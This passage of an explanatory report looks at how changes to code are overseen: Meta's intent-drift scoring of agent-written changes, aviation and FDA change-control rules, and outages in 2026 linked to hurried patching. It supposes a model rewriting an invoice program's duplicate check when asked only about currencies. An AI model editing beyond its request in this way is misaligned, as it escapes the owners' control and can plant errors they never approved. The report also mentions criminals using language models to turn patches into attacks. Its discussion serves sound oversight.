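Keeping the two accounts separate prevents the agent's description of its work from influencing the account of what the code does. The researchers compared the scores with human judgments that sorted 118 changes into five bands. The system chose the same band as the humans 64.4% of the time and was usually close when it was wrong. It recognised most changes that fully matched the intent or missed it badly, but only about a third of those with moderate or significant drift.

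In a live trial, developers who saw the score reduced it by 5.76 points more in their next version than developers who did not. This is weak evidence that seeing the score helped, because the developers chose whether to use the new interface and the reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.05.

Meta also let developers approve their own changes when the system found no problems. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes, but engineers undid 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The paper describes this rate as acceptable for an early version, but a system that picks out safe changes should produce a lower rate than usual, as Meta's RADAR did.

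A tool like this could warn the colleague if a model had rewritten the duplicate check when someone asked only about currencies. But it might well approve the faulty conversion to dollars, because the programmer had requested a conversion. It also doesn't check for code that matched the company's intentions in 2026 but no longer suits it in 2028.

### Change control in aviation and medicine

Aircraft makers must consider more than the lines they edit. The FAA's *AC 00-69*, a guide to best practices, says that the analysis of a change should also cover requirements, design and code that nobody has modified but that the change affects. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes a similar rule in an industry standard for aircraft systems, which sorts every element into one of four categories. Here is how they might apply to the conversion of pounds to dollars:

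| Category | Part of the invoice program | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New | The line that converts the amount | Review and test it |
| Modified | The spending check, if the programmer edits it | Review the edit and repeat its tests |
| Affected | The line that writes the payment instruction | Review it again, although its text is the same |
| Unmodified and unaffected | The check against the supplier list | Rely on the earlier approval |

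A reviewer would find the £6,500 payment in the third row. But the method depends on people sorting the parts correctly. Ariane 5's alignment function belonged in the third row because the flight path had changed, but someone who thought only about its code, which had hardly changed, might have put it in the last row.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a device that uses AI can include a change control plan in its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application for each change it describes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues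 Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications will still require a new application. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

The invoice company could write a similar plan that lets the head of accounts set the limit anywhere between $5,000 and $10,000, as long as a programmer first reruns the old invoices and lists every decision that would change. Any other change would go to the colleague. This would make routine updates faster without giving up control of them, but it would not have helped with the British supplier, because nobody expected the program to need a change.

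### Patching too late and patching too fast

A company that leaves its code alone keeps any known flaws, including those in outdated packages, but patching in a hurry may break something that worked. Both dangers grew in 2026, as AI tools found old flaws faster than people could safely fix them.

On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), quotes an explanation from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said that patching after October's alert about PHP, whose flaws researchers had found partly with AI, had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network failed "during scheduled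 routine maintenance". The two statements are compatible, but neither shows whether the patch was faulty, the testing was too short or the system was old.

Several large companies had outages that month. Microsoft attributed its own partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. The defect went unnoticed for months, so the case is a better warning about fixes that seem to work than about hurried patching. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports that members of Congress saw the rush to patch as a common factor, while Clayton called the incidents unrelated.

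Even if hurried patches caused several outages, slower patching might have been worse. Starks quotes Representative Jim Himes as saying that faster patching might cause more outages but was vital for security. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that criminals already use language models to turn security patches into attacks. Nobody has published a count of the urgent patches that caused no trouble that autumn, so the outages alone can't show how risky fast patching is.

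The invoice company has an option that the NSA may have lacked. If researchers announce a dangerous flaw in the package that reads invoices, the company can switch the program off and have clerks approve its 2,000 invoices a month by hand, about 100 each working day. That gives the colleague a few days to run the patched version on old invoices, compare its decisions with the clerks', and review any code the patch affects. But this works only while the company still employs enough clerks who know how to check an invoice.
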